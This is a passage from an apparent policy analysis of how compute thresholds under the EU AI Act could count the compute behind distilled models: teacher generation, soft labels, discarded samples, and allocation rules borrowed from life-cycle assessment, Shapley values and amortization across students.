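The running example is very different from these plans. Its developer built a very large teacher for general use, and training that teacher accounts for 97 percent of the full-inheritance total.

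### Which operations count as generation?

Running the teacher to write text or assign probabilities clearly counts. Other uses of models to prepare data are harder to classify. Erben and colleagues describe how AllenAI, a research institute, prepared data to teach its Tülu 405B model which answers people prefer. Several outside models and an earlier version of Tülu answered a set of prompts, and another capable model then graded the answers. Epoch AI adds that developers use models to judge, filter and extend existing data, and that the makers of Kimi K2 used them to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

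Grading data can take as much compute as writing it. If a grader as large as the example teacher read all 1 trillion tokens, it would use another 8 × 10^23 FLOP and raise the student's total to 2.1 × 10^24. The rule should therefore define generation as any forward pass that produces, labels or selects the student's training data. A narrower definition would let a developer lower its counted compute by having a small model write many drafts and a large one choose among them.

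### Text, soft labels and discarded samples

The example teacher performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, whether it writes the token or assigns probabilities at that position in an existing text. The student needs 4.8 × 10^10 operations to train on a token, so producing a token takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student on it.

Soft labels often take more compute in total because developers apply them to far more tokens. Discarding text also raises the total, since the teacher has to generate even the text that the developer throws away. In each row of the table, the student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. In the first three rows, 100 billion of those tokens are text from the teacher.

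| What the developer keeps | Tokens the teacher processes | Generation compute (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the teacher's text | 100 billion | 8 × 10^22 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| One token in ten | 1 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 1.28 × 10^24 |
| One token in a hundred | 10 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Soft labels for every training token | 10 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

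If a developer kept fewer than about one in 120 generated tokens, the student would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though teacher text made up only 1 percent of its training data.

The same training example could have taken very different amounts of compute to produce, since a developer might keep the best of 10 responses or the best of 100. Erben and colleagues see this as a reason not to count synthetic data at all. The European Commission counts the discarded samples anyway, because the developer needed them to find the good ones.

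The figure isn't a good guide to capability, even though the Commission's reason is sound. Suppose a developer wants 100 billion tokens of correct solutions. The example teacher solves half of the problems, so it must generate 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A weaker teacher with 40 billion parameters solves one problem in fifty, so it must generate 5 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Both datasets contain only correct solutions, but the weaker teacher's dataset has the higher figure because that teacher failed more often.

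Counting only the kept tokens would remove this distortion, but the total wouldn't match the compute anyone actually used, and it would ignore the benefit of careful selection. A generation-only rule is attractive mainly because it records the compute used, so it makes more sense to count all generated tokens, including the discarded ones.

When a student trains on the same text more than once, the teacher's compute depends on whether the developer stores the soft labels. Suppose the soft-label student's 10 trillion tokens are 5 trillion tokens of text read twice. If the teacher runs alongside the student, it processes the text twice and uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer stores the soft labels after the first pass, the teacher uses half as much, and the student learns the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum excludes repeated calculations within a model because they only replace information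 that the developer could have stored. By the same reasoning, a regulator could count the teacher's compute once for each distinct piece of text.

### The Joint Research Centre study's test

Erben and colleagues would draw the line somewhere else. For any technique whose status is unclear, they ask two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs specific to that model, which depend on the model's current state?

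Under this rule, computation counts if it updates the model's parameters, as ordinary training does, or if it produces inputs tied to the model's current state. Examples of such inputs are games a model plays against itself, training data chosen according to how the model is performing, and soft labels from a teacher. The compute used to write synthetic text does not count if a developer could reuse the text to train other models.

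Under this test, all three text students in the table total 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, while the soft-label student stays at 8.5 × 10^24. If the teacher wrote all 10 trillion of a student's training tokens and the developer kept every one, the teacher would use the same amount of compute as it does for the soft-label student, but none of it would count.

Erben and colleagues argue for excluding generation compute partly on practical grounds. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute, so a developer that trains on it can't add up what those models used. Erben and colleagues also want a company that generates its own data to be treated the same as one that buys it. Excluding generation compute achieves this, but so does counting it in both cases, if suppliers pass on their figures. The Commission didn't follow their advice,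 which they acknowledge conflicts with the AI Act's preamble.

Their clearest case for counting some generated data is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searched through many possible continuations, guided by its neural network. The search chose better moves than the network could have chosen alone, and the network then trained on those choices. Producing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

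Erben and colleagues include AlphaGo Zero's search because the positions it produced suited the network's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The generation-only rule also includes the search, simply because it produced the training data, even though AlphaGo Zero had no separate teacher.

Erben and colleagues based their 20 percent exemption for minor operations on measurement error. Across 23 estimates, compute calculated from chip use differed from compute calculated from model size by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, which they rounded up to 20 percent.

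For a student with the same training compute as in the example, the exemption would cover soft labels on up to 150 billion tokens. If a regulator applied the exemption to text the teacher wrote, the result would depend on how much of that text the developer kept. Generation makes up 14 percent of the total when the developer keeps all of the text and 63 percent when it keeps a tenth.

An operation's percentage of training compute is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Erben and colleagues estimate that Tülu's preference training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's training compute, yet it raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. They would therefore let the regulator demand a full count for any technique it considers risky.

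### Can other models reuse soft labels?

Erben and colleagues separate soft labels from text because, they argue, other training runs can't easily reuse soft labels. *Sparse Logit Sampling*, a 2025 distillation paper by Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, contradicts this by describing how to run a teacher once, store its soft labels and use them to train a family of smaller models.

They solved the storage problem by sampling tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and storing only those samples. About 12 distinct tokens per position were enough. A 300-million-parameter student trained on them reached a loss of 2.75, the same as with the full probabilities, while ordinary training gave 2.81. Storing the 12 most probable tokens instead gave 2.87, because the student never learned about the less likely ones.

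Drawing as few as two or three tokens per position from the teacher reduced the loss to 2.77. A single drawn token would be a label written by the teacher, as easy to store and share as any other synthetic data. As the number of tokens per position increases, there is no obvious point at which other models can no longer use the data.

Stored labels also work about as well as a teacher that runs during training. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher processed the training text once in advance. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, students trained on its stored scores came within 0.14 percentage points of students trained with a live teacher. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) found nearly identical training losses with the teacher's top 100 scores for each token and recommends reusing one stored set across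 many experiments.

Soft labels are still somewhat harder to reuse than text. They refer to the teacher's vocabulary, so a student that divides text into different tokens can't use them directly. *SWE-OPD* (2026), a study of coding models, gets around this by using the positions where the two models' tokens cover the same characters.

Read literally, the two questions would exclude the compute for soft labels on existing text. A frozen teacher doesn't update the student's parameters, and the probabilities it assigns to a web page don't depend on what the student has learned. An annex to the study lists, among the reasons for leaving computation out, that a developer could perform it at any time without affecting the result, which is true of stored soft labels. But the same annex treats how to attribute distillation compute as an open question.

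The answer decides whether the soft-label student's total is 85 percent of the European threshold or 5 percent.

The test works better for on-policy distillation, because the teacher's grades depend on what the current student has just written. In *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter teacher grades a 4-billion-parameter student this way. By the usual approximations, two-thirds of the compute goes to the teacher's grading, a quarter to updating the student and a twelfth to the student's writing. All of it counts under the study's test. It should all count under the generation-only rule too, including the student's writing, for the same reason that AlphaGo Zero's search does.

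But developers have also begun to store these grades. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares live grading with methods in which a frozen reference model writes the text and the teacher scores it once, before training begins. *SWE-OPD* saves attempts at coding tasks with the teacher's scores, then reuses them over many training steps while the student changes.

These scores don't depend on the student's current state, though they may depend on an earlier one. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for a similar case, the stored probabilities from the model's own starting version that Tülu's preference training used, because no other model could use them. A frozen reference model's text is less specific, since it could help any student that starts from the same model.

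A regulator could drop the idea of reuse and count only the compute that depends on the student's current state. That rule would be clearer, but it would exclude most soft labels, and developers could lower their totals simply by storing grades instead of producing them during training. Counting all generation compute avoids having to decide which parts count, though the main difficulty is getting the records.

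### Measuring the expense

A developer that runs its own teacher can measure generation directly. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) recorded the energy used at each stage of distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher to students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Storing soft labels took 11.0 kilowatt-hours and generating text took 10.6, whatever the size of the student. Training a student took between 5 and 30 kilowatt-hours. The teacher therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the energy for the smallest student and about a quarter for the largest. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training it, though it calls this an extreme case.

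Erben and colleagues point out that chip logs can't separate a teacher and a student running on the same processor, so a developer would have to use separate hardware or calculate the teacher's operations from its size and token count. The calculation is easy for a developer that knows both numbers.

A developer that buys its data usually doesn't know how much compute was used to generate it. Lambert and Luccioni suggest publishing stored soft labels and synthetic datasets with a record of how they were produced, including the energy used. A similar record of FLOP, including those spent on discarded samples, would give buyers the figure they need. Suppliers are not obliged to provide one, and some may regard the size of their teacher model as a trade secret.

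The compute used to generate text is harder to estimate in advance than the compute used to produce soft labels. The teacher's size and the amount of text to be labeled determine the compute for soft labels, and the developer chooses both. For generated text, the developer also needs to know how much it will reject, and it may have to generate a trial batch to find out.

### A weak signal of the teacher's quality

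Generation compute depends on the teacher's size and how many tokens it processes, but not on how well it was trained. An untrained model of the same size would use as much compute to generate the same number of tokens, even though its text would be meaningless. Training the example teacher on 75 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would have taken five times as much compute and probably made it more capable. But it would still use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, and the student's total would still be 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP.

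Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's loss depends on the teacher's loss and not separately on the teacher's size. Under the generation-only rule, however, the compute counted for each generated token depends only on the teacher's size. A developer could replace the example teacher with one a tenth as large, trained on ten times as many tokens. Training it would take the same 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but generating the data would take only a tenth as much compute as before, cutting the student's total to 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using a mixture of experts as the teacher would similarly reduce the counted compute, because few of its parameters are active for any one token.

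Adding generation compute can reverse the order of two students. Lambert and Luccioni found that ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter student used 19.5 kilowatt-hours, and the student kept 90 percent of the teacher's performance, averaged over five tests. Distilling a student of the same size from soft labels used 28.4 kilowatt-hours, including the teacher's work, and that student kept 78 percent. These figures measure energy rather than FLOP, but all of the runs used the same type of chip.

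The ordinary fine-tuning in that comparison also learned from a teacher. One of its datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, and the energy figures don't include the energy R1 used to write them. The better student may therefore owe some of its score to a stronger teacher whose generation compute wasn't counted. If so, counting that compute would narrow the gap in compute or even reverse it. The total still wouldn't reflect R1's advantage as a teacher, because that advantage came from R1's training.

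## Assigning a proportional share of the teacher

Between full inheritance and the generation-only rule, a regulator could count a share of the teacher's training:

Total(S) = Own(S) + Gen(S) + σ · Train(T)

Train(T) is the compute used to train the teacher, and σ is the share of it assigned to the student, between zero and one. For the example student, the first two terms sum to 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if σ is above 24 percent.

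Choosing σ is difficult because training a teacher is a joint cost, which a company incurs once for several products and can't trace to any one of them. Similarly, a farmer who raises a sheep can't tell from spending records how much of the feed went into the wool and how much into the meat. The farmer can still decide that the sheep is worth raising if the wool and meat together sell for more than it cost, but anyone who needs a figure for the wool alone has to adopt a convention.

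Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental burdens from raw materials to disposal, has well-developed conventions for assigning proportional shares. To apply them to compute, suppose the example teacher generates 20 trillion tokens over its life. Ten students use 1 trillion each, and the developer's commercial chatbot service uses the other 10 trillion.

### The order of preference in ISO 14044

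The international standard for life-cycle assessment is ISO 14044, whose text Bahamas Trade Info (2025) reproduces. It sets out three steps for a process that serves several products:

1. Avoid dividing the burden if possible, either by splitting the process into parts with separate records or by expanding the system to include the other products.
2. Otherwise, divide it according to physical relationships, meaning the way inputs and emissions change when the quantities of the products change.
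3. If physical relationships don't provide a basis, use another relationship, such as the products' economic value.

The shares must add up to the undivided total. If several methods seem applicable, the analyst must show how the choice affects the result. ISO's 2020 amendment, *Environmental management*, adds that allocation methods reflect value choices, "intentionally or unintentionally".

Splitting the process removes part of the problem. A developer can record the teacher's forward passes for each student separately, so generation compute becomes a separate term. If the teacher was trained further after generating the students' data, the developer can assign that training to the chatbot alone. The earlier training remains shared. The GHG Protocol's *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard*, which companies use to calculate product carbon footprints, describes a similar limit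 at an oil refinery. The company can separate the steps that serve only diesel, but diesel and petrol still come from the same crude oil.

The second step can justify a share based on tokens only if the producer can vary the products independently and the inputs change as a result. ISO requires both before it accepts a physical relationship. Its example is a reaction of ammonia with ethylene oxide that makes three products. The producer controls the mix of products by changing the proportions of the ingredients, and chemistry determines how much of each ingredient a product needs. A kilogram of monoethanolamine, the first product, takes 0.279 kilograms of ammonia and 0.721 kilograms of ethylene oxide.

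A teacher meets only half of this condition. Its developer can generate more text for one student without generating less for another, but the training compute is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP whether the teacher generates one token or 20 trillion. A share based on tokens therefore falls under the third step of the ISO 14044 allocation procedure, as does a share based on revenue.

### Tokens, requests and revenue

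A usage share assigns a student part of the teacher's training compute in proportion to how many of the teacher's generated tokens the student uses. The example student used 1 trillion of 20 trillion tokens, so its share is 5 percent, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings its total to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

But the student's developer discarded nine-tenths of that text, and ISO 14044 assigns burdens to products but not to waste. If all ten students' developers did the same and the chatbot's customers used all of its output, the useful output would be 11 trillion tokens. Each student would account for 0.1 trillion of those, and its share would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, which is also a reason to reject this version.

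A different token share uses the student's training data as the denominator. Teacher text makes up 1 percent of the example student's training tokens, so the student would bear 1 percent of the teacher's training compute, or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This share is easier for a developer to calculate because it doesn't depend on how anyone else used the teacher. But the shares of different students needn't add up to 100 percent, and they can be very odd. The university group's medical classifier would bear all of the teacher's training compute, because the teacher labelled all one billion of its training tokens.

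A developer could also reduce the share by adding other data. If half of a student's 10 trillion training tokens came from the teacher, the student would be assigned 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the teacher's compute. Training on another 10 trillion tokens of web text would halve that to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while adding only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's own training compute.

Usage can also be measured in requests or processor time. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (July 2026), Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues examine how to divide the emissions from training a model among the requests it later answers. Requests are easy to count, but a one-word classification counts as much as a 4,000-token conversation. Processor time tracks resource use most closely, but it requires more instrumentation and is harder to forecast. If the students' data came in 8,000-token documents and the chatbot's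 answers averaged 400 tokens, dividing by requests instead of tokens would cut each student's share from 1.8 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Assigning shares by economic value avoids the need to choose a physical unit. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment*, dividing by revenue or gross margin is common in cost accounting. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a poultry company whose chicken breasts made up 16 percent of the bird's mass but about 35 percent of revenue. The company assigned 35 percent of the burden to the breasts because most consumer demand was for them.

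If each student's developer pays $2 per million tokens and chatbot customers pay $4, total revenue from the teacher is $60 million, including $2 million from each student's developer. Each student's share is 3.3 percent, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The GHG Protocol recommends using the price at the point where the products leave the shared process, or a later price minus the costs incurred since. The shared process here is training, which ends before the teacher generates any text, so the cost of generating the text should be subtracted from the revenue. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that cost is about $560,000 per trillion tokens, and subtracting it lowers each student's share slightly, to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

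Guinée, Heijungs and Huppes (2004) observed in *Economic Allocation* that ISO permits this method without specifying how to carry it out. For teachers, the details would matter a great deal. A company that trains both models would have to invent a price for the teacher's output, and a low price would shrink the student's share. The GHG Protocol treats an output with no economic value as waste that carries no burden, so text the teacher's developer gave away would be assigned none of the teacher's training compute. Bashir and colleagues reject value as a basis for public reporting because a model's apparent efficiency would then depend on how profitably companies used it.

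### What would have happened without the student?

All of these shares are attributional, meaning they divide an existing burden by an agreed rule. A consequential assessment instead counts the changes a decision causes. The GHG Protocol requires the attributional approach for product footprints but says the consequential approach can be useful for public policy. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* (Weidema, 2018) records that an attempt to write both approaches into the ISO standard stalled that year.

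On a consequential view, one more student causes no further teacher training, so its marginal share is zero, as under the generation-only rule. Brandão and Weidema (2026), in *Physical allocation*, similarly object that physical shares imply that demand for a by-product increases the output of the whole process. In the same way, a usage share wrongly implies that buying another trillion tokens causes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

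The marginal share isn't always zero, though. Weidema's draft notes that long-term changes in capacity usually far outweigh short-term effects. Suppose the developer would have trained the teacher on only 12 trillion tokens if it hadn't expected to sell data to the ten students. The students would then be responsible for the last 3 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 7.2 × 10^23 each if split equally. A regulator would struggle to check what the developer would otherwise have done.

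System expansion, the second way to avoid dividing a burden under ISO 14044, relies on a similar hypothetical. In the GHG Protocol's example, a pulp mill emits 1,000 kilograms of greenhouse gases and also produces electricity. Generating that electricity elsewhere on the grid would have emitted 50 kilograms, so the remaining 950 kilograms are attributed to the pulp.

Applying this to the teacher requires deciding what the student's data replaced. If the student's developer would otherwise have trained a specialist teacher with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the data replaced 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The student is assigned that amount, and the chatbot is assigned the remaining 2.7 × 10^25. The student's total is then 1.03 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If the developer would have used more human-written text instead, the data replaced no teacher training, and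 the student is assigned none of the teacher's compute.

Starting from the other product also changes the result. If providing the chatbot separately would have required another teacher of the same size, subtracting that teacher's compute leaves none to assign to the student's data. ISO acknowledges that different ways of expanding a system can produce significantly different results.

### The rules for recycled material

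In both distillation and recycling, one product supplies the material for another. In an example from NCASI (2019), a research organization for the forest-products industry, used office paper becomes tissue paper. An analyst must decide how much of the burden of producing the original fibre to assign to the tissue. The GHG Protocol offers two main methods for doing this.

The recycled content method, also called the cut-off method, assigns all of the original production to the office paper and only the recycling process, such as collecting the paper and removing the ink, to the tissue. Applied to compute, it assigns all of the teacher's training to the teacher, and the forward passes that produced the student's data to the student. When a student trains on private text, the European Commission's guidelines also assign it none of the teacher's training.

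The GHG Protocol offers another way to reach the same answer. It doesn't require companies to count the emissions from making factory machinery or from research and development. A teacher that generates a student's data is arguably more like a machine than a raw material, since it helps make the student without becoming part of it.

The end-of-life method, which the GHG Protocol calls closed loop approximation, works like system expansion. The first product receives a credit for the new material that recycling saves. Under ISO's 2020 amendment, if recycled material has earned this credit, the same amount is counted as a burden on the next product. If the student's data saved its developer from training an identical teacher, the student would be assigned the full 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the original teacher's figure would fall to zero.

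But the GHG Protocol limits this method to recycled material that is interchangeable with new material. Aluminium meets the condition because recycled and new ingots have the same properties. An exact copy of a teacher's weights would meet it too, but text written by the teacher wouldn't, because text can't be run as a model. The recycling rules therefore support treating reused weights differently from distillation. However, they would also subtract the inherited compute from the original model's total, which no compute threshold does.

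### The Shapley value

A regulator could instead look for a division that follows from general principles of fairness. The best-known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the users of a shared facility arrive one at a time in random order, and each pays whatever its arrival adds to the cost. A user's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders:

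φ_i = Σ [|G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n!] · [c(G ∪ {i}) − c(G)]

Here n is the number of users, G is a group that arrived before user i, and c(G) is the cost of serving that group. The sum runs over every group that excludes i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly this group arrives before i, and the second is the cost that i then adds.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The payments add up to the total cost, users who always add the same cost pay the same, a user who never adds any cost pays nothing, and a user's payment for two separate facilities is the sum of the payments for each.

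When every user needs the whole facility, the first to arrive adds its full cost and the rest add nothing. Each of n users has a one-in-n chance of being first, so each pays one nth of the cost. With ten students and the chatbot service as users, each is assigned 3.6 × 10^25 / 11, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ISO 14044 rules for recycled material call for dividing by physical properties, failing that by economic value, and failing that by the number of subsequent uses. The third option gives the same equal shares.

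An equal split ignores differences in usage. If the medical classifier were one of the ten students, it would be assigned 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the chatbot, whereas its share by usage would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The result also depends on what counts as one user. If the teacher's developer divided its chatbot service into five products, there would be 15 users and each student's share would drop to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

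The Shapley value can allow for users with different needs. In 1973, Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen used it to divide the cost of an airport runway. All aircraft share the cost of the first stretch equally, and only those that need a longer runway share the cost of the rest. Suppose a teacher trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have been good enough for all ten students, and only the chatbot needed the larger one. Each student would then bear an eleventh of the smaller amount, or 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chatbot would bear 2.8 × 10^25. This is fairer to the students, but someone has to judge how good a teacher each of them needed.

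The table compares the main rules for the example student.

| Basis for the share | Share of teacher's training | FLOP added | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System expansion, with the data replacing a specialist teacher | 25% | 9 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Shapley value, with eleven equal users | 9.1% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Tokens the teacher generated | 5% | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
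| Revenue | 3.3% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Teacher text in the student's training data | 1% | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Short-run marginal cost, or cut-off | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Only system expansion would put the student above the European threshold. If no method is clearly more suitable, the GHG Protocol advises companies to choose the one that assigns more to the product under study. For a student, that would favour system expansion. But if the chatbot's owner followed the same advice and kept all of the teacher's training, the two companies would count 9 × 10^24 FLOP twice.

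### How AI footprint studies assign training

People who measure AI's environmental effects have begun to face the same choice, and they have mostly avoided assigning the effects of training to later users. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) came out of workshops to plan a carbon standard, Software Carbon Intensity for AI. The report recommended treating training like hardware manufacturing, with its earlier emissions divided among later uses, but said that "a clear apportionment method is needed".

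The foundation's existing formula for hardware multiplies the share of the equipment's expected life that a user reserves by the share of its total capacity that the user reserves. If the example teacher stayed in service for 20 months and a student's developer reserved half of its capacity for two of those months, the formula would give 2/20 × 1/2, or 5 percent.

The finished standard has no such share. According to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*, the standard gives a model's provider and its consumers separate scores, so that each party's score covers emissions it can influence. The foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists training and synthetic data generation for providers and only operation and monitoring for consumers. A student's developer would therefore count the emissions from running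 a teacher. The emissions from training the teacher would apparently stay in the score of the company that trained it, as under the cut-off method.

The provider's score is also a rate, in emissions per FLOP, per training token or per parameter. A small training run and a large one could have the same emissions per FLOP, so the score couldn't replace a compute total.

Mistral AI, a French developer, also separated training from use in its published life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2. The company commissioned the study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and describes it in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. The announcement, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, attributes 20.4 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to training "after 18 months of usage" and reports the "marginal impacts of inference" separately.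 The wording doesn't make clear whether the 20.4 kilotonnes include the 18 months of use. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* interprets the figure as covering both training and use.

The marginal figure is 1.14 grams for a 400-token response. At that rate, a developer that generated a trillion tokens would account for about 2,850 tonnes, none of it from training. If all of the 20.4 kilotonnes came from training and the developer's tokens were a twentieth of the model's lifetime output, assigning the training total by share of usage would add 1,020 tonnes.

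Bashir and colleagues at Amazon explain why nobody has settled on a share. If every company that used Llama 3 reported all of the model's training emissions, the same emissions would appear thousands of times, but if none did, those emissions could go unreported. ISO's methods don't fit well either, because no one can observe how much each company uses an open model, companies won't disclose their revenue from it, and their products don't substitute for one another.

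They list three possible conventions. The original developer alone could report the training compute, each later user could report a fraction of it and explain that fraction, or the developer could publish a fixed amount of training compute to count for every download or request. The third would suit teachers whose training details are secret. The example teacher's developer could announce that each generated token counts for 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP of training, in addition to the 8 × 10^11 FLOP used to generate it, and a buyer could calculate its share without learning the model's size. The developer would still have to forecast the teacher's lifetime output to set the training figure.

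### Where the analogy fails

ISO 14044 bases its inventories on material balances, in which whatever enters a process comes out in its products or waste. Steel used in one car isn't available for another, so a car's share of the steelworks' emissions corresponds to the steel it contains. But teaching a student doesn't use up any of the teacher's knowledge. The tenth student can learn as much as the first, so a student that accounts for 5 percent of the teacher's usage hasn't received 5 percent of its knowledge.

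The difference is clearest with small datasets. If the example teacher had written the 4.3 billion tokens that greatly improved DeepSeek's student, the usage share would be 8 × 10^21 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the teacher's training compute. Adding this share would barely change the student's total, even if the text helped the student as much as it helped DeepSeek's.

System expansion runs into the same difficulty. A tonne of scrap metal replaces at most about a tonne of new metal, but one teacher's text can replace the training of several teachers. If all ten students' developers would otherwise have trained their own specialist teachers, the example teacher's text replaced 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training. That is two and a half times the teacher's own compute, so subtracting it would give the chatbot a negative figure. If the developers would instead have shared one specialist, its training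 compute would still have to be divided among them.

Errors in the division also matter less for emissions than for compute thresholds. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever product it is assigned to, so a poor choice of shares misstates the emissions of individual products but not the total. Under a compute threshold, a poor choice can exempt a capable student. The Green Software Foundation also wants its score to encourage developers to build on pre-trained models, because reuse saves energy, so it has good reason to assign low emissions to reuse. A regulator looking for capable models has no similar reason to assign little compute to a student.

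Proportional shares make more sense for the AI Act's separate requirement that providers of general-purpose models document their energy consumption. The Green Software Foundation points out that the Act sets no standard method for this. Dividing the teacher's electricity among its users according to usage would be meaningful because their shares would add up to electricity that a data centre actually consumed.

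## Splitting one teacher or dataset among many students

Equal division is the simplest way to share out a teacher's compute, because it requires only a count of the students and no record of tokens or revenue. Accountants call this kind of spreading amortization. Each student's total is

Total(S) = Own(S) + [Train(T) + Gen] / n

Here n is the number of students, and Gen is the compute the teacher used to generate their shared dataset. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), a study of machine translation, includes the teacher's training in a student's footprint and notes that if K students reuse the same teacher, each could be assigned 1/K of the teacher's share.

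### A fourth student changes the status of the other three

In the running example, training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and generating the data took 8 × 10^23, so there are 3.68 × 10^25 FLOP to divide.

| Number of students | Teacher compute each student bears | Each student's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 × 10^25 | 3.73 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.84 × 10^25 | 1.89 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.23 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 |
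| 4 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^23 |

With three students, each student's total is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adding a fourth student puts all four totals below it, even though the first three models have not changed.

A student falls below a threshold C once n exceeds [Train(T) + Gen] / [C − Own(S)], which is 3.87 in this example. If the teacher had taken 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it would take 19 students to bring each one below 10^25, and two to bring each one below the US threshold of 10^26.

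Each new student lowers the totals by less than the one before. Going from n students to n + 1 lowers each total by [Train(T) + Gen] / [n(n + 1)], so adding the second student lowers it by 1.84 × 10^25 FLOP and adding the eleventh by 3.3 × 10^23. Miscounting the students therefore matters most when a teacher has few of them.

Students can share a teacher without sharing a dataset. If each student needs its own trillion tokens, each counts the full compute for generating them, and only the teacher's training compute is divided by n. With four students, each would total 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would take a fifth student to bring the totals below the threshold. Live on-policy distillation works this way, because the teacher grades text that one student has just written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the compute for running a larger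 teacher, which could have gone into training the student, from the compute for preparing the teacher, which can be divided among several uses.

The European guidelines count the compute used to generate training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose two students train on the same stored soft labels for 12 trillion tokens. If each student's total includes all of the teacher's forward passes, as the guidelines apparently require, each total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Splitting the forward passes evenly between the students would reduce each total to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

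A regulator would also have to define what counts as a student. Lambert and Luccioni count training runs, so each time a developer repeats a run with different settings or a different random seed, another student shares the same soft labels. By that count, a developer that trained the example student four times and released the best version would have four students, and the released model's total would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If only released models counted, there would be one student, with a total of 3.73 × 10^25 FLOP.

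The split also depends on whether the teacher's own use counts. If the chatbot service is treated as one more user of the teacher's training, three students are enough to bring each student's total down to 9.7 × 10^24.

### The number of students is unknown at first

When a developer trains the first student, it usually doesn't know how many others will follow. This makes it hard to divide the shared compute under any law that applies during training. European providers, for example, have to estimate a model's cumulative compute before a large run begins.

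Carbon accountants have the same difficulty with the number of tokens a model will process over its lifetime. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies, notes that this number is commercially sensitive and that outsiders can't verify it. The number of students would be at least as hard to find out when the students belong to different companies, since a supplier may not want to reveal its customers.

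The table compares six ways to handle this. Four identical students train on the example dataset, one per quarter, although the developer had expected ten. The last column gives the total teacher compute that each method assigns to the four students. The true total is 3.68 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Method | First student's final total | Fourth student's final total | Teacher compute assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
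| First student bears everything | 3.73 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.68 × 10^25 |
| Divide by the forecast of ten | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.47 × 10^25 |
| Divide by the current number and restate | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.68 × 10^25 |
| Each new student bears half of what remains | 1.89 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.45 × 10^25 |
| Equal amounts per quarter for two years | 5.1 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.84 × 10^25 |
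| Restate, but with a minimum share of 30% | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 4.42 × 10^25 |

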